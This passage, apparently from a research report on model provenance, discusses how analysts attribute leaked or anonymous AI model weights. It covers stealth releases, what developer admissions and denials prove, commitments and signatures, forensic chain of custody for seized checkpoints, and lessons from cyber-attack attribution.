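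| Llama3-V | Claimed as the developers' own training of Llama 3 | Copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | About a week | Unpublished training data, shared mistakes | Shared code, on its own |

Tokenizer tests did best among the methods that need only access to a model's interface, but they also led to the Microsoft theory. They worked when the analyst used varied strings and compared several candidates. In Hunter Alpha's case, they could provide evidence against DeepSeek, but they didn't lead anyone to Xiaomi.

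gpt2-chatbot, Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha all identified themselves correctly. That is a better record than the tests described earlier would suggest, but three cases are too few to outweigh those tests. Xi notes that people running models from Ox Alpha's family on their own computers have seen them claim to be Claude.

### The cases that are missing

Outsiders are probably less successful than this record suggests, because a case can count as a success only if the model's origin became known. Xi listed 20 stealth releases from nine companies but could check whether the listed specifications fitted the true model for only ten, because the others lacked either an archived launch page or a known developer. All ten fitted at least roughly, but most of their launch pages already contained hints about the model's origin, so the result is little evidence of how often an analyst would identify a fully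 anonymous model.

Suppose outsiders name the right developer in eight of ten solved cases but only four of ten unsolved ones. Their true success rate is 60 per cent (12 of 20), but the public record shows 80 per cent. In practice, nobody can calculate the true rate, because the answers to the unsolved cases are unknown. A case that everyone wrongly considers solved is even harder to notice. If Xiaomi had cancelled MiMo-V2-Pro and said nothing, people might still think Hunter Alpha was an early DeepSeek V4.

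Big Pickle, available through the coding service OpenCode since 18 November 2025, remains unidentified. Xi could not run the token test on it because the service did not give usable token counts. Xi suggested GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, with low to medium confidence, mainly because the listed context window was 200,000 tokens. But Big Pickle appeared almost three months before GLM-5's release, so either Zhipu tested GLM-5 there unusually early, the service has changed the model behind the name, or the suggestion is wrong. Xi declined to name a developer for another anonymous model, Aurora, because its context window was too common to be informative.

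Most of the companies behind stealth models also intend to be identified eventually. They want feedback from users who don't know whose model they are testing, and Politis points out that the mystery also creates publicity. Hindustan Times reported that ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba had also launched models in 2026 without claiming them at first. Such a company hides its name for a week or two and has little reason to replace its tokenizer or forge its token counts. NDTV Profit described Ox Alpha as a preview of a planned product, and Z.ai had an obvious interest in claiming the praise. Someone who has stolen a model, or a state that has secretly trained a forbidden one, would try much harder to remove the clues and would have no launch planned to reveal the model's origin.

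## What a developer's confirmation or denial proves

Most of the stealth models in the last section were identified when a developer claimed them. A developer knows far more about its own models than an outsider can measure, but it may have reasons to mislead. An analyst therefore has to ask how likely the developer would be to make the same statement if it weren't true.

### Five kinds of statement

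| Statement | What the speaker knows | What the speaker may gain | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Usually the model's whole history | An end to the questions | Lineage, if the weights are public |
| Denial | Usually the model's whole history, though a press office may not know what every team did | Reputation, sales, protection from lawsuits | Little, unless the company opens its records |
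| Refusal to comment | Possibly nothing yet | Time, and no risk of a false statement | Nothing |
| Takedown request | That the files look like the company's own, or misuse its name | Fewer copies in circulation | The notice, if the website publishes it |
| Claim of credit | The model's whole history, if the claim is true | Praise and customers | Whether the claimant can supply matching weights |

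A company might ask Hugging Face to remove either a genuine leak or a fake that uses its name. If Anthropic had asked for Numbat's removal, the request alone wouldn't have shown which it was. The lack of a request doesn't prove much either, since Mistral let Miqu stay online even though it was a genuine leak.

A refusal to comment means little if a company never comments on leaks. If it usually denies false rumours within hours, its silence is more informative.

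### How much a statement should change an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company trained an embarrassing leaked model. The percentages below are illustrative guesses about how the company would respond:

| Response | If it trained the model | If it didn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 98% |
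| Denies it | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 36% |
| Refuses to comment | 20% | 9.5% | 2.1 | 68% |

An admission multiplies the odds that the company made the model by 60, while a denial cuts them by a little less than half, because companies almost never admit to an embarrassing model that isn't theirs but often deny one that is. For a government that would deny making the model 99 per cent of the time if it had made it and 99.9 per cent of the time if it hadn't, a denial would lower the probability only from 50 to 49.8 per cent.

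An admission is weaker evidence if other companies would like to have made the model. If a company that hadn't trained the model would falsely claim it 10 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 60 to 3, and the probability that the company making the admission trained the model is then 75 per cent. Mensch's statement about Miqu was partly this kind of admission, because the leak was embarrassing but the model was very good.

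A single statement can also mix points that hurt the speaker with points that help, so the analyst should judge each one separately.

### Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor called the model "frontier-level" in its launch post and mentioned continued pre-training, but didn't name the model it had started from.

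*Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) quotes an X user who was experimenting with the web address to which Cursor sends its requests and found a model name that referred to Kimi, the family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5, and They Didn't Tell* identifies the user as Fynn and reports that the post had 444,000 views within a day.

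Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pre-training, then wrote that his team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it "identical to our Kimi tokenizer". He concluded that Composer 2 was almost certainly a fine-tuned Kimi, and asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence or paying fees. According to DeepakNess, in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, several Moonshot employees posted that Cursor had not asked them for a licence. They later deleted these posts, and some people guessed that Cursor had paid for a licence in the meantime.

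On 20 March, Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to see Kimi K2.5 "provide the foundation". Willison (2026) reproduces the post, which also described Cursor's use of the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI as "part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor confirmed the base model too. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called not mentioning it "a miss", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). Later that month, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 and gave how well it predicted Cursor's own code as one reason for choosing it.

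Outsiders could check only some of this. Other users could look for the model name as long as Cursor kept sending it. The name doesn't prove where the weights came from, but Cursor had apparently written it for its own systems, so it is better evidence than a name chosen for the public. Kimi's tokenizer is public, so outsiders could also have compared token counts, though a match would not have shown that the weights were related. They couldn't compare the weights, because Cursor offers Composer 2 only as a service.

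The evidence for Composer 2's lineage therefore rests mainly on Cursor's admission, which is convincing because it went against Cursor's interests. The Decoder suggests that Cursor had kept quiet to avoid conceding that it couldn't build a leading model from scratch. Cursor admitted it only under pressure, but this doesn't weaken the admission much, because pressure would hardly make a company credit a competitor's model that it hadn't used. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports Kimi's role as fact, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built its next model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5 as well.

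The rest of Cursor's account is less certain. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base model. If so, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot had. The claim makes Cursor's contribution look larger, and outsiders cannot check it.

The claim that the use was authorized is also hard to check. Moonshot and Cursor had opposite interests in who got the credit, so their agreement about the base model is good evidence. But both benefited from ending the licence dispute, and neither has published the contract. Moonshot's statement doesn't give the date of the authorization, so the employees who complained may not have known about the arrangement with Fireworks, or the companies may have reached an agreement after the complaints. The deletion of the posts doesn't settle which happened, because people delete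 posts that have become inconvenient as well as posts that are wrong.

### Huawei's denial

On 4 July 2025, Yoon and colleagues published an accusation on GitHub that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, based mainly on the 0.927 correlation. The next day, Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, stated that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*.

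Huawei had strong reasons to deny the accusation whether or not it was true. Dunya News' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* reports that the lab described Pangu Pro MoE as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* explains that Huawei was trying to show that these chips could replace Nvidia's. An admission would have damaged its chip business as well as its research reputation. The denial should therefore only slightly lower an analyst's estimate of the probability that the model was copied.

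The lab also acknowledged in its statement that it had used "portions of open-source code from other open-source LLMs", and said it had marked the copyrights (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). This explains why Huawei's code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", which *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (Zhang, 2025) reports that critics had found. Open-source licences usually require anyone who copies code to keep such notices. A developer who had copied only the code would have left the notice in, and so might one who had also taken the weights. The notice therefore shows that Huawei reused Alibaba's code, but it is little evidence of whether Huawei also took the weights.

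Press reports of Huawei's denial include no explanation for the correlation and no offer to show checkpoints or training logs. The quoted denial also doesn't rule out training on text generated by Qwen or enlarging an older Huawei model. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July.

An anonymous text called *盘古之殇* (roughly, "The Sorrow of Pangu") followed on 6 July. Its author claims to work on the Pangu team and gives details of offices, codenames and Saturday shifts as proof. The text makes these allegations:

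- Huawei's laboratory for small models made Pangu Pro MoE by training Qwen-2.5 14B further, while claiming internally that it had enlarged its own 7-billion-weight model.
- The lab tried to remove Qwen's watermark, partly by deliberately training on bad data.
- The lab had earlier built a 135-billion-weight model from Qwen 1.5 110B, and later built a 718-billion-weight model from DeepSeek-V3.

None of this is an established finding. The author says that some of the account, including the watermark story, came from colleagues, and produced no internal records for fear of being caught. Details about offices could show that the author worked at Huawei, but not that the allegations are true. The author also defends another Pangu model as honestly trained from scratch, but this is weak evidence that the account is balanced, because the author's own team trained that model and the accused lab was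 the team's internal rival.

Some of the allegations could be tested. The author claims that the disputed 135-billion-weight model had 82 layers while its supposed predecessor had 107, that its weights had almost the same distribution as Qwen's, and that Huawei supplied it to outside customers. A customer who still has the files could compare them with Qwen 1.5 110B. Pangu Pro MoE's weights are public, but the author alleges that Huawei used enough compute training it to have trained a similar model from scratch. That much training would make a match harder to find.

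The February 2026 version of *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025), a paper about comparing weights, still listed Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin". So far, Huawei's reuse of code is the only part of the accusation that both sides accept.

### How a developer can prove authorship

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its claim needs evidence that an impostor couldn't easily produce. A copy of the leaked weights is no help once the public has them. Earlier checkpoints are much better evidence, because someone with only the finished weights can train them further but can't recover the earlier stages.

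An impostor might mix the leaked weights with random numbers and call the result an early checkpoint. But the mixture would probably produce nonsense, while a real checkpoint from halfway through pre-training already produces good text. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the token vectors of Llama 3.2 3B and left its other weights unchanged. When the noise was as large as the vectors, the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 54.1 to 26.0 per cent, about the level of guessing. An examiner could also restart training from one checkpoint with the recorded data and check whether training arrives at the next one.

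A developer could also reveal the random seed it used, so that an examiner can regenerate the starting weights and compare them with the finished ones. An impostor would have no practical way to find a seed that fits. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed were still clearly related after training on different data, while models with different seeds showed no significant relationship. However, these models were trained on at most 12 billion tokens, so the connection may be harder to detect after a full training run. Two developers with the same architecture, software and seed would also start from identical weights, so the developer should use an unusual seed.

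A watermark key can also support a claim but, like planted answers, only if the developer chose it before the leak. If the mark is a pattern of tiny additions and subtractions in the weights, a cheat could forge a key that fits perfectly by comparing the leaked weights with any similar model and writing down a plus wherever the leaked weight is higher and a minus wherever it is lower. Mensch didn't describe Miqu's watermark, so outsiders couldn't use it to check his statement. Publishing the key would help others remove the mark or plant it in another model, so a developer may prefer to show the key only to an examiner. If the mark is missing, the claim could still be true, because further training can erase many watermarks, according to Yoon and colleagues.

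The developer can prove that it had the evidence before the leak by making a dated commitment: it publishes a hash of its seed and watermark key before training and reveals both later. If the seed is a small number, others could find it by hashing every possibility, so the developer should include a long random number in the data it hashes. A third party, such as a newspaper or a timestamping service, should record the date. A commitment to the finished weights is weaker, because a thief could make one too. An examiner should also ask how many commitments the developer has made, since it could publish thousands and reveal the contents of only the most convenient one.

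### Proving that one didn't train a model

Huawei could use the same methods to support its claim that it trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch. The random initial weights and a series of checkpoints leading from them to the published weights would be good evidence against the accusation. *盘古之殇* says that Huawei requires its teams to record versions and lineage, but alleges that the accused lab ignored these rules.

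A company falsely accused of training a secret model has a harder task. It has no checkpoints to show, so it would have to account for nearly all its computing power to prove that it had no opportunity to train the model.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which provide 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and its records account for 85 million of them. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A leaked model with 70 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would therefore have needed

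6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training the model takes about 583,000 chip-hours, so the missing 2.6 million chip-hours would be enough to train four such models. To rule out even one such training run, the records would have to cover more than 99.3 per cent of the company's capacity, and the company would also have to show that it had not rented or hidden other chips. Fine-tuning somebody else's model would be even harder to rule out because it takes far less compute.

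The records also have to be genuine. A company can rewrite its own logs, but it can't easily change hashes it published during training or a cloud provider's logs. In Cursor's case, Fireworks' logs could show when Cursor began using Kimi.

An examiner can also pick entries at random and rerun the training they describe. If the company had disguised the secret run as other work, about 0.67 per cent of entries would be false, assuming that each entry covers the same amount of compute. The examiner would have to rerun about 450 entries for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false one. A guilty government would probably refuse such an inspection, but an innocent one might also refuse, because the records would reveal how it trained its other models.

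## Chain of custody for captured weights

The chain of custody for weights from a seized machine is the record of who held them, when, and what each person did to them. An examiner can use it to show where investigators found the weights and that nobody has altered them since. It can't establish who trained them, although other material from the same machine may help with that.

### Integrity, origin and authorship

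Suppose the police copy a weight file from a server and compute its hash, and a year later an expert computes it again in court. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the file since the police first hashed it. With SHA-256, a common hash, the chance that an altered file would match by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷.

The hash can't confirm that the police took the file from the warehouse, because an officer who downloaded the same file at the station would get the same hash. A court has to rely on what the officers wrote down, what other people saw and what else was on the disk.

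Establishing who trained the model is harder still, because the hash would be the same whether the owner of the warehouse trained it, stole it or downloaded it from Hugging Face. A file forged before the police arrived would also pass the hash check.

### Standards and court rules

ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) is the usual reference for handling digital evidence. It covers identifying, collecting, copying and preserving evidence, and one of its aims is to help countries exchange it. An annex lists the minimum paperwork for handing evidence over, which would matter if a country had to convince a foreign government using weights it had seized. The standard predates large language models, but the four activities it covers don't depend on what the files contain.

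In American federal courts, Rule 901 requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it claims, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011). The difficulty depends on the claim, so authenticating "the files from this server" is much easier than authenticating "the company's secret model". *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* lists an expert's comparison with an authenticated specimen as one example of such evidence. An expert could compare seized weights with the company's own copy, but somebody would first have to authenticate that copy.

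Since December 2017, two further rules have let a qualified person certify some digital evidence in writing. Rule 902(13) covers records that a computer system generates, such as server logs, and Rule 902(14) covers copies checked by a method such as hashing. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a technician who copies a phone in San Diego, checks the copy's hash and sends it to a colleague in Atlanta for analysis. Unless the other side objects in time, the first technician can certify the copying in writing, and only the colleague has to testify. The same arrangement would work for copying a server that holds model weights.

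The article also describes United States v. Browne, in which Facebook's records could confirm that messages had passed between certain accounts at certain times, but not that the defendant was behind the account named "Billy Button". Prosecutors proved that with other evidence, including his statement to the police and a phone from his home. Similarly, a certified record from Hugging Face could show which account uploaded Miqu and when, but not who was using the account.

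In a criminal trial, the accused also has a right to confront witnesses. A technician can certify that a copy is exact, but an analyst who concludes that the weights descend from Qwen would probably have to appear in court and answer questions.

Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to a program's output offered without an expert, such as a similarity score from Cisco's kit. The party offering it would have to show that the method was reliable and that the program had applied it properly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposal. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that some critics feared the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data. Others objected that it wouldn't help when a party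 denied having used AI.

In June 2026, the committee that reviews such proposals sent the rule back for further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports plans for a small conference on it that autumn. The rule-makers are also considering an amendment on deepfakes. An existing rule, 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate evidence by describing the process that produced it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this confuses authenticity with reliability. The distinction matters for model comparisons because a printout can be an authentic record of a program's output even if the program identified the wrong parent model.

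### Seizing a checkpoint

If investigators find a model checkpoint on a running server, they should copy the server's memory first, because switching the server off erases its memory and may lock encrypted disks.

The investigators then connect the disks through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read a disk but not change it, and copy every bit. The copy, called a disk image, includes the free space, which may still hold deleted files. Servers often spread each file over several disks, so the investigators need all the disks and a record of how the server combined them.

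Next, a program hashes each shard and writes a manifest listing every file's name, size and hash. It then hashes the manifest. Changing one bit of any shard would change that shard's hash, and therefore the manifest and its hash, so a single 64-character hash is enough to verify all 4 terabytes. At two gigabytes per second, hashing the shards takes about 33 minutes.

The investigators should hash the disk image as well, but the manifest is more useful later. If a disk error damages one shard, the other 399 will still match their hashes in the manifest. An outside expert can also check a single shard against the manifest without receiving the others, which helps if the model is secret or dangerous.

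Witnesses from outside the agency should watch the copying and sign a paper record of the manifest's hash. The investigators can also send the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the weights. The timestamp proves that the manifest existed by then, but not that the shards were on the server when the police arrived. If the police entered at 9:00 and obtained the timestamp at 15:00, a dishonest officer had six hours to add files. Only the witnesses and the written record can rule that out, so at least one witness should be someone the accused party trusts.

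The investigators then seal the original disks and analyse only copies. Everyone who takes over a disk or a copy signs for it and records the time and purpose. If somebody later disputes the analysis, both sides can open the seal together and repeat the hashing.

### What to take with the weights

The other files on the server can say more about authorship than the chain of custody does:

| Item | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
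|---|---|---|
| Training logs | When the training ran and how the loss fell | Anyone can edit them |
| Optimizer state | That somebody trained this model further | It covers only recent training |
| Training code | Data sources, settings and random seeds | Developers share code |
| Access records | Who logged in and how the files arrived | People share accounts, and intruders delete entries |

Finding an optimizer's saved data with the weights on a server is good evidence that somebody trained the model there or copied the files from where it was trained. Developers usually leave this data out when they publish a model, because running the model doesn't require it. The optimizer is the part of the training program that decides how much to change each weight. Adam, the usual type, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. A gradient measures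 how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. For a model with seven billion weights, these averages take up 56 gigabytes at four bytes each, compared with 14 gigabytes for the 16-bit weights themselves.

An optimizer state found with the weights isn't good evidence that the same people trained the model from the start. Many optimizers keep a running average of squared gradients, and a common setting multiplies the old average by 0.95 at each step and adds 0.05 times the new square. After 60 steps, the old average is weighted by only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. A thief who fine-tuned a stolen model for a few hundred steps would therefore have an optimizer state that contained almost nothing from the original training, so investigators should look for earlier checkpoints too.

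Access records might show that all 400 shards arrived over the network in one night, or that a training program wrote them on the server. Traces of other software can also help. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) identifies the files left behind by three popular programs for running models (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp). It compares disk images made before and after installing the programs and downloading models. An examiner who finds only such traces has reason to think that the owner ran the model but didn't train it.

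### Weight files that run code

Opening some weight files runs a program, which is another reason to work on copies. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, traditionally saves weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, some of which call functions by name. These functions normally build tensors, but a malicious file can call one that deletes files or sends data over the network. This happens during loading, before anyone runs the model.

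Newer versions of PyTorch limit by default which functions a weights file can call when it is loaded, but older versions and other programs may not. Safetensors files can't run malicious code this way because they hold only a header and numbers. Hashing doesn't protect against malicious code, since a malicious file also has a valid hash.

An analyst can list a pickle file's instructions without executing them, then convert the weights to safetensors on an isolated machine. The conversion changes the file's hash, so the analyst should record the hashes before and after, along with the conversion program and its version.

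### Recovering weights from a running machine

If a server's disks are encrypted, the only readable copy of the weights may be in its memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) described AiP, the first program that recovers whole models from memory. This is difficult mainly because the memory of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, holds long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one tensor ends and the next begins. The tensors' names, shapes and addresses are in the computer's main memory.

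AiP searches main memory for the object that represents the model, follows its links to each layer, and uses the shapes and addresses there to identify the model's weights. In one example, the first layer had dimensions of 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, or 864 weights. AiP found three candidate tensors for that layer, and only one had the right shape.

The researchers tested AiP on 30 models, the largest with 94.6 million weights, and recovered all of them, with recovery times ranging from 74 seconds to almost six hours. Each recovered model had the same accuracy on test data as the original. This shows that the copies worked, though a few wrong weights might go undetected.

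*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) also recovered the model's program code. Its tool, ZEN, recovered all 21 models in its test, including Llama 2 with 6.7 billion weights and Llama 3 with 8.0 billion. Llama 3 is about 85 times the size of AiP's largest model, but far smaller than the leading models, which may be spread over many GPUs.

ZEN also compares each model with a library of seven base models, and the paper reports 100 per cent accuracy in attribution. That figure greatly overstates ZEN's usefulness for finding a developer, because seven of the 21 test models were the base models themselves and the right answer was always in the library. ZEN also compares only structure and code, ignoring the values of the weights. The published scores imply that code counts for about three quarters of the total.

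As a result, ZEN attributed Llama 3 to Llama 2, and the paper counts this as correct. The two models have almost the same structure, although their code differs considerably. But the weight test described earlier found no sign that Llama 3.1 70B had started from Llama 2 70B. ZEN similarly traced YOLOv10, an image model from Tsinghua University, to YOLOv8, from the company Ultralytics. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest using such a finding in court to show that a system reuses Ultralytics' code. That is a reasonable claim, but the finding doesn't show who trained the weights. To learn that, an analyst should compare the weights ZEN recovers directly with those of known models.

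Both tools assume that the machine runs standard software and doesn't encrypt its memory in hardware. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a machine serving a model loads the weights once, in large continuous blocks, and never changes them. Investigators can therefore copy the memory at any time while the service is running. CloakLM scrambles this layout to keep thieves from extracting the model, and the scrambling would hinder investigators too.

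Weights copied from memory are weaker evidence than weights from a disk because the original is lost when the machine is turned off, so it can't be sealed. Only the investigators' copy remains, and its hash can't be used to verify anything that happened before they made it. Investigators should copy the memory twice if they can. Both copies should contain the same weights if the machine was only serving the model, but not if it was training the model, since training changes the weights at every step. The recovered tensors also won't match a file's hash if the serving software has rearranged or converted them, so analysts have to compare the weight values directly.

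### What outsiders can check

Investigators may also download weights that someone has posted anonymously, or receive them from an intelligence service that won't reveal how it got them. What an outsider can check depends on the route:

| Route | Integrity | Origin | Evidence of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered seizure | Since the first hash | Warrant, witnesses and sealed disks | The weights and everything else on the machine |
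| Anonymous download | Since publication, if people kept hashes or copies | The website's records | The weights and any files posted with them |
| Secret interception | Since the service published a hash or handed over a copy | The service's word | The weights and whatever else the service releases |

Anonymous downloads are the easiest to check for later changes, because many people can hold the same files. But the uploader may delete the page, so somebody should archive it at once and record the hashes. Even an archived page may need authentication. In the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, who was accused of leaking secrets to WikiLeaks, the judge would admit the prosecution's archived copy of a WikiLeaks page only if the archive's records custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to testify. Under the newer rules, a certificate might be enough.

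Secret interception by an intelligence service is the hardest route to verify. The service may have an interest in blaming the accused state, and it could refuse to name its source whether the source is real or invented. It could reveal the source to a judge or a few allied governments, but everyone else would have to trust them.

The service can strengthen its case by publishing the manifest's hash as soon as it obtains the files, much as a developer can commit to a model before a leak. Suppose police seize the same files from a laboratory three months later. Anyone can then check that the service already had the files, so it can't have copied them from the seized server after the raid. The hash doesn't rule out that the service planted the files in the laboratory.

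With any of the three routes, investigators can send identical copies to several independent laboratories. Before starting, the laboratories compare manifest hashes to confirm that they all received the same files. The investigators should also include some unrelated models, without saying which they are, to detect any laboratory that tends to report false matches.

Suppose each of three laboratories has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly matching the weights to the accused company's model. If their errors are independent, all three will make this mistake in only one case in 8,000. The errors are less independent if the laboratories use the same software or reference library. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that somebody planted a genuine copy of the company's model on the server. All three laboratories would correctly match that copy, so their agreement does not reduce the 1 per cent.

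### What a signature adds

A developer can sign a model by signing the hash of its manifest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are unchanged and that the holder of the secret key signed them. The chain of custody for captured weights normally starts when investigators first hash them, but a signature can extend the proof of integrity back to when the developer signed.

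*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software that signs models of any size or format. OpenSSF, the open-source security group behind it, says the software supports several types of key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that, with its signing service, the user checks the files against a claimed identity and the provider that confirmed it. A self-signed certificate is weaker evidence because anyone can create one in any name. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the software, reports that Nvidia's model catalogue is adopting the standard.

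If captured weights have a valid signature from a company, the company must have signed them or lost control of its key. The signature is much better evidence of a connection to the company than a hash alone, but it doesn't prove that the company trained the model.

Stolen weights will rarely have such a signature. Developers have most reason to sign the models they release, and a thief may take an internal checkpoint that nobody signed. If there is a signature, the thief can publish the weights without it. Quantizing or fine-tuning the model makes the old signature invalid, and the thief can't make a new one without the developer's key. A missing signature is therefore no reason to doubt that a leak is genuine.

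More captured models might have signatures if developers also signed their work during training. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an AI security industry coalition, promotes tamper-proof records about models. A laboratory that secretly trained a forbidden model is unlikely to sign it in its own name, but it might use private keys internally to protect its files from tampering. Investigators should look for keys on a seized server. If one key verifies both the checkpoint and files that the laboratory admits are its own, the laboratory will struggle to deny a connection to the model.

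## Weighing the evidence as cyber-attack analysts do

An analyst may finish an investigation with a dozen clues about captured weights, some strong, some weak, and several that repeat one another. People who attribute cyber-attacks have long had the same problem, and they have developed ways to combine clues, describe the remaining doubt, and decide whether a government was behind the group they have identified.

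### Three levels of analysis

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the technical level, analysts work out how an attack happened. At the operational level, they reconstruct its overall design and profile the attacker. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually increases from the technical level to the strategic one. Log files can show how intruders entered a network but rarely why, so a conclusion about a government depends more on assumptions and other sources.

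Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* similarly distinguishes between tracing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. With a leaked model, comparing weights is technical work, while finding out whether a ministry ordered the training is strategic. An extremely small p-value in a test of the model's lineage does not reduce uncertainty about the ministry's role.

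Rid and Buchanan's example of a successful attribution is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government and university networks discovered in 1998. The traces in the networks were not enough to identify the intruders. A Defense Department team added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images, which could show whether suspect buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. Investigators then attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An agency investigating a secret model could similarly look at images of data centres, records of chip purchases and messages between staff. Few private analysts could get such material, and Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with much certainty.

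### Comparing malware with models

Most of the clues that Rid and Buchanan describe have a counterpart for models:

| Clue in a cyber-attack | Counterpart for a model | Main weakness for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a known malicious program | Hash of a known weight file | Any change to the file changes the hash |
| Reused code | Reused tokenizer, architecture or base model | Other developers may have the same parts |
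| Attackers' working hours | Times in the training logs | Anyone can edit them |
| Language settings and slang in the code | Comments, folder names and stock statements | A forger can plant them |
| Servers and domain names | Upload account or training cluster | The account may be the leaker's |
| Choice of targets | Tasks the model was fine-tuned for | Many developers want the same abilities |
| An attacker's online handle | The uploader's handle | It may lead only to the leaker |

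Reused code is stronger evidence of who wrote a program when fewer people could have obtained it. Rid and Buchanan note that some code is so common in attacks that it hardly helps to identify anyone. But Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the later spying program Duqu shared important code that was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both. Similarly, a shared private checkpoint is stronger evidence of a common developer than a shared public base model, which many developers could have used.

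An online handle can be very useful to someone investigating a cyber-attack. In 2014, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike investigated an attacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration data linked the name to a man called Chen Ping, and photographs in his online album led the researcher to a building in Shanghai that was the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Investigating miqudev, the account that leaked Miqu, in the same way might have identified the customer's employee, but it would not have shown that Mistral had trained the model. Attackers usually act for the organization that an investigator wants to find, but a leaker may be a disloyal employee or an enemy of that organization.

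Another difference is that an attack often depends on servers that investigators can watch. When Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, published a report on the spying operation Careto in February 2014, the operators shut the operation down within an hour. Rid and Buchanan point out that the manner of a shutdown can also be a clue, since a slow one may mean that a large bureaucracy had to approve it. Leaked weights are finished and work without the developer keeping anything running, so an analyst can't provoke a reaction from them or wait for the next attack.

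On the other hand, the weights remain available after the developer learns of the investigation. Anyone with a copy can test them again, including with methods that didn't exist when the weights leaked. Zhu and colleagues published their test of Miqu's descent from Llama 2 in 2025, the year after the leak, and a sceptic can still repeat it.

### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shared several features with the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. SBS reported that Kaspersky obtained a sample from a ski resort, one of its customers.

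Some of the similarities were in the code. Olympic Destroyer and an older Lazarus program both overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, but only the Lazarus program then renamed and deleted each file. Kaspersky, on its research site Securelist, called similar code no more than a weak link. Cisco Talos, a security research group, explained that two groups may take code from the same source, or one may copy another's features to mislead analysts.

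The Rich header seemed to be much better evidence. This is a block of data, added by Microsoft's programming tools, that records which tools built a program. Kaspersky's researchers found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus programs. According to their account in Security Affairs, the header matched no other file known to the company, harmless or malicious.

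The researchers began to doubt that Lazarus was responsible when they visited the affected site in South Korea. The motive and some of the methods didn't fit the group, IT-Online reported, so the researchers went back to the header and checked each of its features by hand. The features didn't match the code in the program because somebody had forged the header to imitate Lazarus.

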